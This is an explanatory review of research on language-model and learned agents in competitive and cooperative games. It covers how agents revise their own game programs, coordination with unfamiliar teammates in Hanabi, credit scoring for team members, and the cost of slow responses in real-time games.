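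These were 2025 models, and their losses do not describe current ones. The best recent comparison uses twelve games from an annual contest at Tsinghua University, where people write programs for a new game each year. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, collected 1,920 of the contestants' programs and froze them. They then gave each of seven models the rules and a limited number of trial games:

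- up to 128 small matches against opponents of the model's choice, with detailed replays
- up to 16 evaluations against every program in the pool.

A model's final score was that of its best evaluated version, and the researchers reported the middle result of three runs.

Opus 5.5, working in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, finished above every human program in six of the twelve games. None of the seven models did so in the other six, but Opus 5.5 was never far from the top:

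| Game | Human-written programs | Opus 5.5's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Dorado | 323 | 2 |
| AntWar | 114 | 5 |
| AntWar2 | 191 | 5 |
| Miracle | 253 | 6 |
| Generals | 197 | 10 |
| LOTA | 200 | 15 |

The models did worst in games with long rulebooks. At least one model came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. Human-written bots are also still ahead in some games that people have worked on for years, such as StarCraft.

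The records of one model, GLM-5.3, show uneven improvement. In Dorado, two players mine gold, recruit heroes and try to destroy each other's base. GLM-5.3 began in 41st place. Its program counted dead miners as if they still occupied a mine, and sent several heroes to one mine although their yields weren't added together. GLM-5.3 found and corrected these and other mining errors, and rose to 14th. It then concentrated its upgrades on two heroes and jumped to third, gaining 148 Elo points in one revision. Other ideas, such as always using a hero's power of sacrifice, dropped it to around 45th. It restored its best version before trying again, and finished second.

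Unlike most edits in CodeClash, each of GLM-5.3's edits in Dorado addressed a fault evident in its games. But in three of the twelve games, GLM-5.3 stopped improving early. The researchers tripled its budget in those three and in AntWar2. Its best version stayed the same in two of these four games and rose a few places in the other two, but did not reach the top in any.

Keeping only the best version means that the score can never fall, but a lucky evaluation can raise it. This is less of a problem than it might be, since each evaluation covers the whole pool and the big jumps in Dorado came with specific corrections. The human programs never responded to the models, so the study measures improvement against fixed opponents.

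### What the AtCoder result adds

The AtCoder World Tour Finals, an annual contest in Japan, provide the clearest sign of how fast models have improved at programming. In the heuristic division, contestants try to get the highest possible score on an open-ended task. In 2025, an OpenAI model led this division for most of its ten hours but finished second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak.

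In 2026 an OpenAI system beat every human finalist in both divisions of an AtCoder programming contest, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score in the heuristic division. In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the best human, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system couldn't have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

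The system improved its work during the contest, solving one problem after several failed attempts and about three hours. But AtCoder doesn't test adaptation to an opponent. Every contestant works on the same fixed problems and can't interfere with anyone else's program, so a better solution stays better until the end. In a game between players, an edit that helps against one opponent may hurt against another, and it may stop working when the opponent changes. The result therefore shows that current models have far more of the programming skill that CodeClash required, but it doesn't show that they are better at understanding an opponent.

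### Does it help to see more of the rivals?

In Core War, Yang, Lieret and colleagues let each of three models read its opponent's code from the previous round, so it no longer had to infer the opponent's strategy from match logs.

| Model | Rounds won, code hidden | Rounds won, code visible | Rounds in which it looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 74.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 53.2% | 99.3% |
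| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 22.7% | 52.9% |

The three models played only each other, so GPT-5's gain had to come from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini, which may have understood the code well and still lost ground. The code may not explain GPT-5's gain either, since GPT-5 gained the most but looked at the code least often. Each model played only 20 tournaments under the new rule, and rounds within a tournament tend to have the same winner, so chance could explain much of the difference.

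*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes another contest in which agents revised their programs, this time for playing chess, bridge, poker and Gomoku. After each of four rounds, every agent received the match logs, the ranking and all the other agents' programs.

CATArena's main contribution is a way to separate improvement from starting skill. The starting score is the agent's average result against the other agents' first programs. For improvement, the system plays every version of every agent against every other version from all rounds. This gives each version a score G, its average result against this whole collection. The improvement score is the slope of the straight line that best fits G over the rounds:

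slope = Σ(n − n̄)(Gₙ − Ḡ) / Σ(n − n̄)²

Here n is the round number, and n̄ and Ḡ are averages over the rounds. Suppose an agent's versions score 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60. The slope is 0.065, meaning the agent's score rises by about that much per round. If the third version crashes and scores 0, the slope falls to 0.01, even though the first and last scores are unchanged. Fu and colleagues intend this drop, because an agent that breaks its own program halfway through isn't improving reliably.

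Most agents showed no clear trend. The best starters were often not the best improvers. In Gomoku, for example, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-Coder wrote the two best first programs in a group of six agents but had the two worst learning scores. Fu and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that starting well and improving are separate abilities. Part of it, though, is probably because an agent whose first program turned out unusually well has little room to rise, and its next one is likely to be closer to its normal standard.

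CATArena also distinguishes *counter-adaptation*, which is learning from opponents, from *self-improvement*, which is learning from one's own earlier attempts. An agent can do well at one and badly at the other, and the agents had trouble benefiting from both at once. In most cases, agents that read one another's code came to choose more similar moves in the same positions, especially in poker. Copying a good rival may help an agent play better, but it also makes the field less varied.

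The agents' average score seemed to improve from round to round in some games but not in others. Its correlation with the round number was 0.75 in poker, 0.42 in Gomoku, 0.24 in bridge and −0.74 in chess, where later programs tended to be worse. None of these correlations is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which with only four rounds requires a value above 0.95 or below −0.95.

Replays of other players' games can help too. Yang, Liu and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 recordings of matches between human-written programs in place of its own small matches. It reached 15th place in Miracle, a tactical game where it had been stuck at 26th, but finished 19th instead of fifth in AntWar. A player can learn strategies from other players' games that it would never have tried, but it can find out where its own program fails only from games it has played itself.

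The choice of opponent also mattered. In each of three games, GLM-5.3 did worst when it could practise only against the top four programs. It did better when it chose its own opponents, and in two of the games it did best by starting against the 30th-ranked program and working upwards. A player that loses badly to everyone learns little about which of its changes helped. In all three games, detailed replays also led to better programs than knowing only whether each match was won.

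### Evolving a team's code against changing opponents

Other systems generate hundreds of revisions and select among them by match results. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, used this approach for a capture-the-flag contest between teams of three simulated boats. Their earlier neural networks had failed to beat hand-written code, so they started from four hand-written programs and had a language model improve them.

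Their system, FAMOU, repeats the following steps 400 times:

1. It picks a program to improve, using a version of the bandit rule described for StarCraft bots.
2. A language model reads the program and its results against each opponent, then writes a complete new version.
3. The new version plays three games against each opponent in the pool.
4. If it looks like a new champion, it plays 20 games against each opponent as a check.
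5. A confirmed champion joins the pool, so later versions have to beat it as well. The opponent that the champion handles worst gets twice its previous weight in the score.

Step 4 was essential. In an early trial, scores from three games per opponent barely correlated with scores from 20 to 40 games (the correlation was 0.11). Selection makes this problem worse. If 100 versions all have a true win rate of 50% and each plays 15 games (three against each of five opponents), the luckiest will usually win 12 or more. A system that selects versions by this score will then adopt a champion that appears to win at least 80% of its games but is no better than the program it replaced.

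Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two similar systems that kept their opponents fixed. All three used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the final test included five opponents that none of them had met during development:

| System | Won against familiar opponents | Won against new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74% | 62% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78% | 34% |
| OpenEvolve | 69% | 31% |

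ShinkaEvolve, which had learned to beat five particular programs, does best in the first column but loses most of its advantage against unfamiliar opponents. FAMOU's changing pool of opponents seems to have produced more general skill, which fits the earlier finding that small networks adapt better when trained against varied opponents.

The comparison is limited because each figure averages only three runs and FAMOU played many more games due to its extra checks. The tests of its separate parts are even less reliable because each was run only once. The version without the 20-game check scored lower than the version without any of the three new features, which is hard to explain unless chance had a large effect.

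An outside contest offers some confirmation. At AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, the evolved program came first in the 2026 capture-the-flag round robin on real hardware and third in simulation. It also had tactics that none of the four original programs contained, such as simulating each of 23 possible headings for a second and a half before choosing where to steer.

Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* uses a similar method in Core War. It adds one new program to the set of opponents each round, and the programs became more robust over the rounds.

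### Telling adaptation from luck

As with the StarCraft bots, a rising win rate alone doesn't show that a player has improved. The simplest way to check is to save every version and test them all against the same opponents.

In *LLM Skirmish* (2026), five models wrote scripts to play a strategy game and rewrote them between rounds. Five tournaments of five rounds each produced 125 scripts. The organisers played every script against every other, 7,750 matches in all, and calculated the average win rate of each model's scripts by round. Between the first round and the last, the win rate rose by 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, 16% for GLM 4.7, 7% for GPT 5.2 and 6% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Gemini 3 Pro's first-round scripts won 70% of their matches, more than any other model's, but its later ones won only 15%. It had put more of the previous results into its prompt than the other models did, and the organisers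 suspect that this overload harmed its work.

The replay rules out changes in the opponents as an explanation for the gains, but not luck in how the scripts turned out. Each average covers only five scripts, and scripts by the same model varied widely, with Grok's win rates ranging from 6.5% to 75%. If the scripts that a model writes in one round have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference between two averages of five has a standard error of about 13 points. The gains of GPT 5.2 and Grok could then easily be due to chance. Settling this would require more tournaments, not just more matches between the same scripts.

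Even a real gain may have nothing to do with the opponent. A second draft is often better than a first one because the writer has had more time. To find out, researchers could play the old and new versions against two sets of frozen programs, one being the rival whose games the model had studied and the other a group of strangers:

| What happened | Result against the rival | Result against strangers |
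|---|---|---|
| The player improved in general | Rises | Rises about as much |
| It adapted to this rival | Rises | Changes little, or falls |
| It drifted | No consistent change | No consistent change |

Another control would be to give some agents the logs of their own matches and others the logs of other agents' matches, and allow both groups the same number of revisions. If both groups improved equally against their rivals, the information about their opponents made no difference.

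*RevengeBench* (2026) has a model rewrite its program over five rounds against an opponent that never changes. The model sees none of the opponent's code in one condition, a reconstruction based on the opponent's behavior in another, and the real code in the third. Because the opponent is fixed, differences between the conditions measure how much the extra information helps, which the Core War test in CodeClash couldn't do.

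*Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) describes OASE, a method for testing revisions to an agent's skills during a competition. It compares the revised skills with the current ones under matched conditions, while the other agents are also changing. The researchers tried it in sealed-bid auctions and in a market where competing firms choose how much to produce. Agents using OASE accepted far fewer revisions than those using the baseline method, and their final behaviour was closer to the game's equilibrium.

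## How well do agents play with teammates they have never met?

An agent that joins unfamiliar teammates has to guess what they can do and how they will interpret its actions. In ad hoc teamwork, it may have time to learn about them during play. *Zero-shot coordination* is a stricter version in which separately built players have to coordinate from the first move. The builders know their players will have unfamiliar teammates, but they can't arrange a plan for the game together.

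Players trained together often fail with teammates they have never met because they rely on private conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without talking, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

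Two players that train together soon settle on one of the nine levers worth 1 point, say lever 4, and score every time. A stranger trained in the same way may have settled on lever 7. Nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so strangers match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 by choosing the tenth lever, the only one both could single out. Players trained by ordinary self-play don't choose it because it scores slightly less in training.

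Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, trains a player with a partner that sees the game's labels randomly shuffled. "Lever 4" then means a different lever to each of them, so they can't coordinate by label, and both learn to pull the tenth lever. To use the method, the builder must know which labels can be swapped without changing the game.

### Hanabi

Most research on this problem uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone else's cards but not its own. Together they try to build five stacks, one in each colour, from 1 up to 5. A perfect game scores 25. On its turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a hint token to tell a teammate which of its cards have a certain colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game.

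Partners can give a hint a meaning other than its literal one. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play its leftmost card. This rule saves hints if both players know it but wastes cards and lives if only one does.

Hu and colleagues measured the damage with SAD, then the best training method for Hanabi. They trained twelve networks with each version of the method and paired them with one another:

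| Training method | Score with its own training partner | Score with separately trained players |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores in the first column hardly change, so they did not predict the collapse in the second column. In one pair of SAD players, one player used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card" and the other understood it as "play your second card". The extra task of predicting whether each card in the player's own hand was safe to play or discard encouraged players to use the literal content of hints.

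Twenty members of a board-game club also each played one game with the best Other-Play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. The test was small, but it suggests that avoiding private conventions also helps with human partners.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) removes conventions in another way. A player trained with this method interprets its partner's earlier moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so a hint conveys only its literal content. In three-player Hanabi, these players scored 20.52 when playing with themselves and 20.41 with separately trained players, while Other-Play scored 23.98 and 17.36, respectively. Giving up conventions therefore lowered scores by about 3.5 points with familiar partners and raised them by about 3 with unfamiliar ones.

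A simpler method has since set a new record. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, took a standard training method and raised its *entropy bonus*, which rewards a network for keeping its choices random. They explain the problem with a game in which both players receive the amount shown:

| | Partner picks X | Partner picks Y | Partner picks Z |
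|---|---|---|---|
| You pick X | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| You pick Y | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| You pick Z | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair that trains together settles on X or on Y and earns 2. Strangers who each trained this way with someone else choose differently half the time and average 0. But if the entropy bonus keeps your partner choosing all three options about equally often during training, X earns you 2 against X, −2 against Y and 1 against Z, an average of a third of a point. Z earns 1, so you and your partner both learn to prefer it. After training, you both stop randomising and always choose Z.

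Forkel and colleagues prove that, for players simple enough to store as a table of choices, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same strategy. In Hanabi, separately trained networks scored over 24 points together, almost as many as with their own partners. But the bonus can also lead all the runs to the same bad strategy, as it did in Yokai, another cooperative game.

All of these cross-play scores come from separate runs of one method by one research group. They show that the method doesn't produce clashing conventions, but they are weaker evidence about partners from another builder, whose agents may follow conventions from a different method.

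### Do language models share conventions?

Language models learn from much of the same human writing, so they might share conventions without training together. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in Hanabi in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. They tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, and the best averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with 18 to 23 for experienced people. When they replaced one player in an all-o4-mini team with Grok-3-mini, the mixed teams scored between the 11.3 of all-o4-mini teams and the 14.9 of all-Grok teams. Grok added about 1.7 points in teams where it took a fifth of the turns.

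This is much better than SAD's drop from 24 points to 2.5. But Ramesh and colleagues tested only one pair of models, and the two had the same instructions and note format. Separately built agents would probably differ in both.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested newer models in games that isolate the problem. In Cat & Dog, Alice sees which of the two animals is behind a wall and Bob doesn't. Alice has four options:

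- She can turn on a light that Bob sees, at no cost.
- She can leave the light off, also at no cost.
- She can remove the wall for 5 points, so that Bob sees the animal.
- She can end the game, which earns the pair 1 point.

Bob then names an animal or stops. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and stopping earns half a point. Partners who have agreed that "light on" means "cat" can score 10 every time. Strangers cannot know whether the light means cat or dog, so their best plan is to remove the wall, which deducts 5 points and leaves them with 5 after a correct guess.

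Hayler and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, each write programs to play both roles. They told the models that these programs would play with separately written ones. They then mixed the programs, and repeated the test after giving every model a short set of principles.

| Who plays Alice and Bob | Average score | With written principles |
|---|---|---|
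| The same program | 9.75 | 5.50 |
| Two programs by the same model | 2.41 | 4.55 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 | 4.46 |

If every program chose the meaning of the light by tossing a coin, strangers would average 0, and the models did no better. Some programs listed "cat, dog" beside "on, off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so "off" meant cat. A program working from a German description might reverse the alphabetical order of the animals, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

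More capable models didn't reliably do better. When models chose moves directly instead of writing programs, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 6–11% of the time. Claude Opus 5 went from 0% to 74% as the researchers let it reason for longer. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, nearly always found the safe plan.

Shared language did help when the labels suggested only one answer. In a similar game, the first player had to signal a card numbered 1 or 2 by choosing move A or C. Most programs paired A with 1 and C with 2, and programs written by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10, compared with 8 for the safe option. Language models may therefore coordinate well with strangers when there is one obvious reading, and badly when there are two. In a small version of Hanabi, many failures happened because the player receiving a hint assumed it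 should play every hinted card, which the player giving the hint didn't intend.

The written principles tell a model to avoid any signal that it could replace with an equivalent one. They nearly solved Cat & Dog, but they lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's score in a ten-round version, where players have time to establish a convention and then use it. Grok averaged 95.8 points without the principles and exactly 50 with them, because it took the safe option in every round. The principles also didn't raise scores in the small version of Hanabi. They help only if builders adopt the same text in advance, which tournament entrants normally don't do.

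*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that agents also coordinate worse when they reason about each other to different depths, for example when one predicts its partner's move and the other also considers what its partner expects. It proposes an agent that adjusts to its partner's depth during play. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), even teams of identical models averaged only 6.2% of the possible score at the hardest setting.

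### Crediting one member for a team's result

To find out who deserves the credit for a shared score, organisers can shuffle the teams. Suppose four players, A, B, C and D, play in every possible pair:

| Pair | AB | AC | AD | BC | BD | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

C scores 4 with B and 6 with A. D scores 5 with B and 7 with A. Both C and D score 2 points more with A than with B. The simplest explanation is an *additive model*, in which each player contributes a fixed amount and a pair's score is the sum of those amounts. TrueSkill makes a similar assumption about teams.

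To find the contributions, start with the total of all six scores, which is 33. Each player appears in three pairs, so this total counts every contribution three times, and the four contributions add up to 11. A's three pairs score 8 + 6 + 7 = 21. That sum counts A three times and each of the others once, so

21 = 3A + (11 − A), which gives A = 5.

The same calculation gives B = 3, C = 1 and D = 2, and these four numbers reproduce all six scores exactly.

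Now suppose that C and D share a private convention and score 9 together instead of 3. The total rises to 39 and the contributions have to add up to 13. The same method, which is also the least-squares fit, now gives:

| Player | Original contribution | After CD rises to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 4 |

D ties with A, and C overtakes B, although C and D play no better with A or B than before. The new numbers also fit badly. The predicted scores are 6 for AB and 7 for CD, but the actual scores are 8 and 9.

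Organisers can detect this by splitting the four players into two pairs and adding the pairs' scores. If contributions are fixed, every split gives the same total. Originally, AB + CD, AC + BD and AD + BC all came to 11. After the change, AB + CD comes to 17 and the others stay at 11. Fitting only the five pairs other than CD gives back the original contributions of 5, 3, 1 and 2. If C and D have the same builder, leaving out their joint games would therefore be sensible.

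Even a perfect fit doesn't show whether agent A is good at understanding its partners or plays so well that any partner benefits.

### RoboCup and Pommerman

RoboCup, an annual robot soccer competition, introduced drop-in games in 2013. Organisers formed teams from players built by different groups, without telling the players who their teammates were. In the simulated leagues, they scored each player by its average goal difference over all its games. Human judges also rated teamwork in the league with real robots.

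Groups that were good at ordinary soccer also tended to do well in drop-in games. MacAlpine's *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges* reports correlations between the two sets of rankings of 0.58, 0.79 and 0.73 for 2013 to 2015, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much of the drop-in score may therefore have measured running and kicking. MacAlpine also warns that results from a few games are too noisy to evaluate a player, and leaves open how best to measure teamwork.

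Adapting to teammates didn't always help. The University of Texas at Austin's players chose their roles according to what their teammates were doing. This worked well in a league where the players had similar skills but did harm where skills varied widely, probably because a good player could leave the ball to a bad one. Some entrants barely tried to cooperate. In RoboCup Standard Platform League's *2016 Drop-in Player Strategies* (2016), one group says that its robot sent teammates accurate messages but ignored all of theirs, and that the group used the games to test new features.

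The Pommerman team competition at NeurIPS in 2018 didn't test how well agents play with strangers, because each entrant submitted both members of its team. In the game, two teams of two place bombs in a maze and try to be the last team surviving. Each player saw only a small area around itself, had a tenth of a second to move, and couldn't send messages. In *Pommerman*, Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) hoped that the game would encourage research on playing with unfamiliar teammates.

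The Pommerman tournament had 25 participants, according to *Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019), which describes the runner-up among the players that learned by training. Programs that searched ahead through possible moves took first and third place overall. The best learning player struggled to learn to collaborate with a teammate it couldn't see, according to its builders' paper, *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (2018).

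The final ranking was also uncertain. The builders of the first- and third-placed programs wrote in *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios* (2019) that there were too few official matches to support conclusions. They played 1,000 more between each pair of leading teams, and the results sometimes differed from the official ones.

### The Alignment League Benchmark

Softmax, an independent research lab, designed a contest that required players to cooperate with strangers. Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes the contest's first game, *Cogs vs Clips*, in which a team of agents gathers resources and defends a colony against automated opponents. Builders submitted individual players, and the system drew teams from them at random. Everyone on a team received the same score. Players could communicate only by moving and showing small symbols such as a heart, so they had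 to infer most of what their teammates intended.

In a later version of the game, teams captured and held territory. Players took on specialised roles, such as mining or capturing, and no role could succeed alone. Softmax's *CoGames*, the documentation for the game package, explains how a player moved from a qualifying pool to a competition pool by scoring above a threshold. The main measure was Value Over Replacement Policy (VORP):

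VORP = average team score with the player − average score of teams made up only of others in the pool

In the original example with four players, A's pairs average 7 and the pairs without A average 4, so A's VORP is +3. B gets +0.3, D −1 and C −2.3, which is the same order as the fitted contributions. VORP also has the same weakness, since A and D tie at +1 if C and D score 9 together.

A positive VORP therefore means that a player improved the average result among the players then in the pool. The player might have understood its partners, mined unusually fast, or shared a convention with several of them. Comparing how well it plays with strangers and with copies of itself would help separate these explanations. A fast miner should do well in both cases, while a player that depends on a private convention should do much better with its copies.

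By the end of May 2026, Softmax had replaced the benchmark's game package with a new system called Coworld. The old games were not carried over because they depended on infrastructure that no longer exists, according to the notice on the Python package index, PyPI's *cogames* (2026). Softmax now runs a wider set of leagues, which people enter with the help of coding agents.

One of these leagues plays Hanabi in teams of four. Softmax's *Hanabi* lists seven entrants, with ratings from 792 to 1,322. It recommends using average scores instead of ratings, because teammates always tie, but it shows only the ratings. A tie brings two Elo ratings closer together, so something other than these shared scores must have produced the 530-point gap, and the table is poor evidence of who the best teammate is. Each entrant is a prompt, and Claude makes the moves for all of them, so the league can compare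 the instructions that people write but doesn't test whether different models can work together.

Softmax describes the benchmark as a measure of "organic alignment", meaning how well agents align with one another through shared understanding and mutual adaptation, without a hierarchy. In AI safety, *alignment* usually means that a system's aims are ones people would endorse. The benchmark can't test this because the game sets the agents' aim. All members of a team gain from the same points, so an agent designed only to maximize its score has an incentive to be a good teammate, and it would be just as useful to a team with a harmful goal.

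The shared score also removes any conflict between helping the team and helping oneself. The Concordia scenarios, which included strikes and village alliances, tested this conflict more because agents could gain by letting others down. Softmax plans to go further, with games in which agents develop shared goals and eventually learn to align around shared values. Until a game makes agents choose between the team's interests and their own, a high score is evidence of coordination skill, and "teamwork benchmark" would be a more accurate name.

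## What happens when fast and slow agents play on one team?

A real-time game keeps moving while a player thinks. *Latency* is the time between an agent's observation and the moment its action takes effect. An action is *stale* if it suited the game when the agent observed it but is wrong by the time it takes effect. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the game Snake. A model chose a left turn that was safe when it observed the game, but it took 824 milliseconds to answer, and the snake moves every 667 milliseconds. The snake therefore moved down before turning left, and the turn took it into a fatal object.

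Slow agents also make fewer decisions. In a five-minute game, an agent that needs ten seconds per decision makes 30, while one that needs half a second makes 600.

### A worked example

Suppose two models play Pac-Man together. A controller acts 15 times a second, while a planner repeatedly looks at the game, thinks for one second and then sends its advice. *The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026) used roughly these speeds.

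The planner looks at time 0 and its advice arrives at 1 second. The controller follows that advice until the next arrives at 2 seconds, so one piece of advice guides 15 actions. The first relies on information that is 1 second old, and the last on information that is 1.93 seconds old. Whether this matters depends on how long the advice stays correct:

| Advice | Correct until | Actions it suits |
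|---|---|---|
| "A ghost is coming from the left" | 1.3 seconds after the planner looked | 5 of 15 |
| "Most of the food left is in the top corner" | 10 seconds after the planner looked | 15 of 15 |

If the planner took half a second, its advice would never be more than a second old, and the ghost warning would suit every action. If the planner controlled Pac-Man directly, it would act once a second instead of 15 times, and always a second late. So it makes sense for the planner to handle what changes slowly and the controller to handle the ghosts.

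### Speed on its own

Agents built on small models answer faster than those built on large ones but often make worse decisions. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off with one family of models in simulated stock trading and the fighting game Street Fighter. They also compressed the models by storing their numbers with fewer bits, which makes a model faster but less accurate.

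| Task | Parameters | Average bits | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 14 billion | 16 | 1.30 s | +17.2% in a day |
| Trading | 14 billion | 8 | 0.80 s | +23.1% |
| Trading | 14 billion | 7.2 | 0.71 s | +26.5% |
| Trading | 7 billion | 16 | 0.62 s | −3.3% |
| Trading | 7 billion | 8 | 0.39 s | −12.9% |
| Street Fighter | 7 billion | 7.2 | 0.35 s | Rating 2.33 |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 6.8 | 0.20 s | Rating 5.99 |
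| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion | 8 | 0.14 s | Rating −1.25 |

The fastest model wasn't the best at either task. In trading, moderate compression helped the largest model, but the 7-billion-parameter model lost money at every speed. Street Fighter accepts only about five actions a second, so compressing a model to answer in less than 0.2 seconds made it play worse with no benefit from the extra speed. The best version of the 3-billion-parameter model won 80% of its matches against the uncompressed version, while a more heavily compressed one that answered in 0.18 seconds won 12.5%.

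The trading figures are less reliable than the pattern. They cover two stocks on one day, and the researchers chose how much a quicker answer improved the price. A return of 26% in one day suggests that profits were far easier to make on their simulated exchange than on a real one.

A model can also trade speed for quality by reasoning longer before it answers. Yu (2026), in *LOLPlay*, tested this in League of Legends, a battle game in which each player controls one champion. Agents saw screenshots, used a mouse and keyboard, and attempted 36 tasks. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra:

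| Reasoning effort | Mean response time | Responses per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.5 s | 44 | 25.0% |
| Medium | 8.4 s | 38 | 25.0% |
| High | 16.7 s | 27 | 16.7% |

The drop from 25.0% to 16.7% is a difference of only three tasks, which could easily be luck, and Yu notes that the experiment doesn't isolate delay as the cause. Speed also helped little when a model misread the screen. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash answered in 2.8 seconds at low effort but completed only 5.6% of the tasks, and in one recorded game it repeatedly clicked on the wrong places in the shop.

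Across all three models that Yu tested, 38 of the 40 successes were in tasks such as buying equipment or learning abilities. No agent made a required kill or helped a teammate make one. The extra responses at low effort therefore seem to have helped with slow tasks, but even seven seconds was probably too long for combat. In one extreme case, GPT-6 Astra took 145 seconds to respond to a fight. By then its champion had killed a monster and died, and the next screenshot showed an inactivity warning where the agent had clicked.

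Pausing the game gives cleaner evidence because the model and the task stay the same. Pan and colleagues did this with 60 tasks, ten in each of six types of game. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per answer, with Jev, a model that scores a list of options instead of writing text and takes about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six types when the game was paused, but when the game kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. Speed wasn't enough for a high score, since none of the 13 models tested averaged more than 17.

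Another way to isolate speed is to slow one model down artificially. The author of *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in StarCraft II, where it faced the weakest built-in opponent, a simple program that reacts much faster:

| Time per answer | 6 s | 12 s | 18 s | 25 s | 31 s | 37 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won out of 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The model's orders go into a queue that keeps running while it generates its next response, which helps explain why it lost only one more game when its response time tripled. At longer response times its results collapsed, although the model hadn't changed.

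A commenter on the post objected that such tests underestimate slow agents, because the model had never learned to play at those speeds. A player that knew it was slow could, for example, rely on defences that fire without orders and concentrate on its economy. The author replied that models that reason during play might work this out. The experiment couldn't test this because it used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model that can't reason in that way.

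### When the whole team is slow

*ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how delay affects teamwork in a shooting game. In its cooperative level, four copies of one model collect coins while gun turrets fire at them, and the copies can't send each other messages. In the paused version, the game waits for every player at each step. In the live versions, it advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds without waiting. Scores run from 0 to 1.

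| Player | Response time | Team, paused | Team, 250 ms | Team, 40 ms | Alone, paused | Alone, 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.2 s | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 s | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.2 s | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Hand-written bot | Almost none | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Gemini fell from first to third in this table, and the hand-written bot beat every language model in the live team game. Wang and colleagues conclude that cooperation is particularly sensitive to delay.

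The single-player results, from the same task without teammates, make this less certain. Gemini lost most of its score there too, which means much of its team's loss had nothing to do with coordination. Delay did hurt the team more in proportion: at 40 milliseconds, a lone Gemini kept 17% of its paused score and the team of four kept 5%. GPT-5.4 shows the same pattern. But Qwen-3.5 27B, which is much faster, kept 52% of its score as a team and 42% alone. Delay therefore appears to hurt teams more than single players only with the slowest models, whose live scores are so close to zero that small differences look large in proportion.

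One of the game's rules also hurts slow players especially, because each action lasts for one step and the player then does nothing until its next answer arrives. At 40 milliseconds per step, Gemini acted in about one step out of 81 and stood still in the rest. In the games that Pan and colleagues used, the last accepted control stays active while the model generates its next answer, so a slow player at least keeps moving.

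In the level where every player fights for itself, Gemini still came first when the game ran live, although its score fell from 0.82 to 0.54. The weakest models improved slightly. In a separate test against other opponents, the score of a player that acted at random also rose, from 0.09 to 0.12. These gains probably came about because the stronger players got worse.

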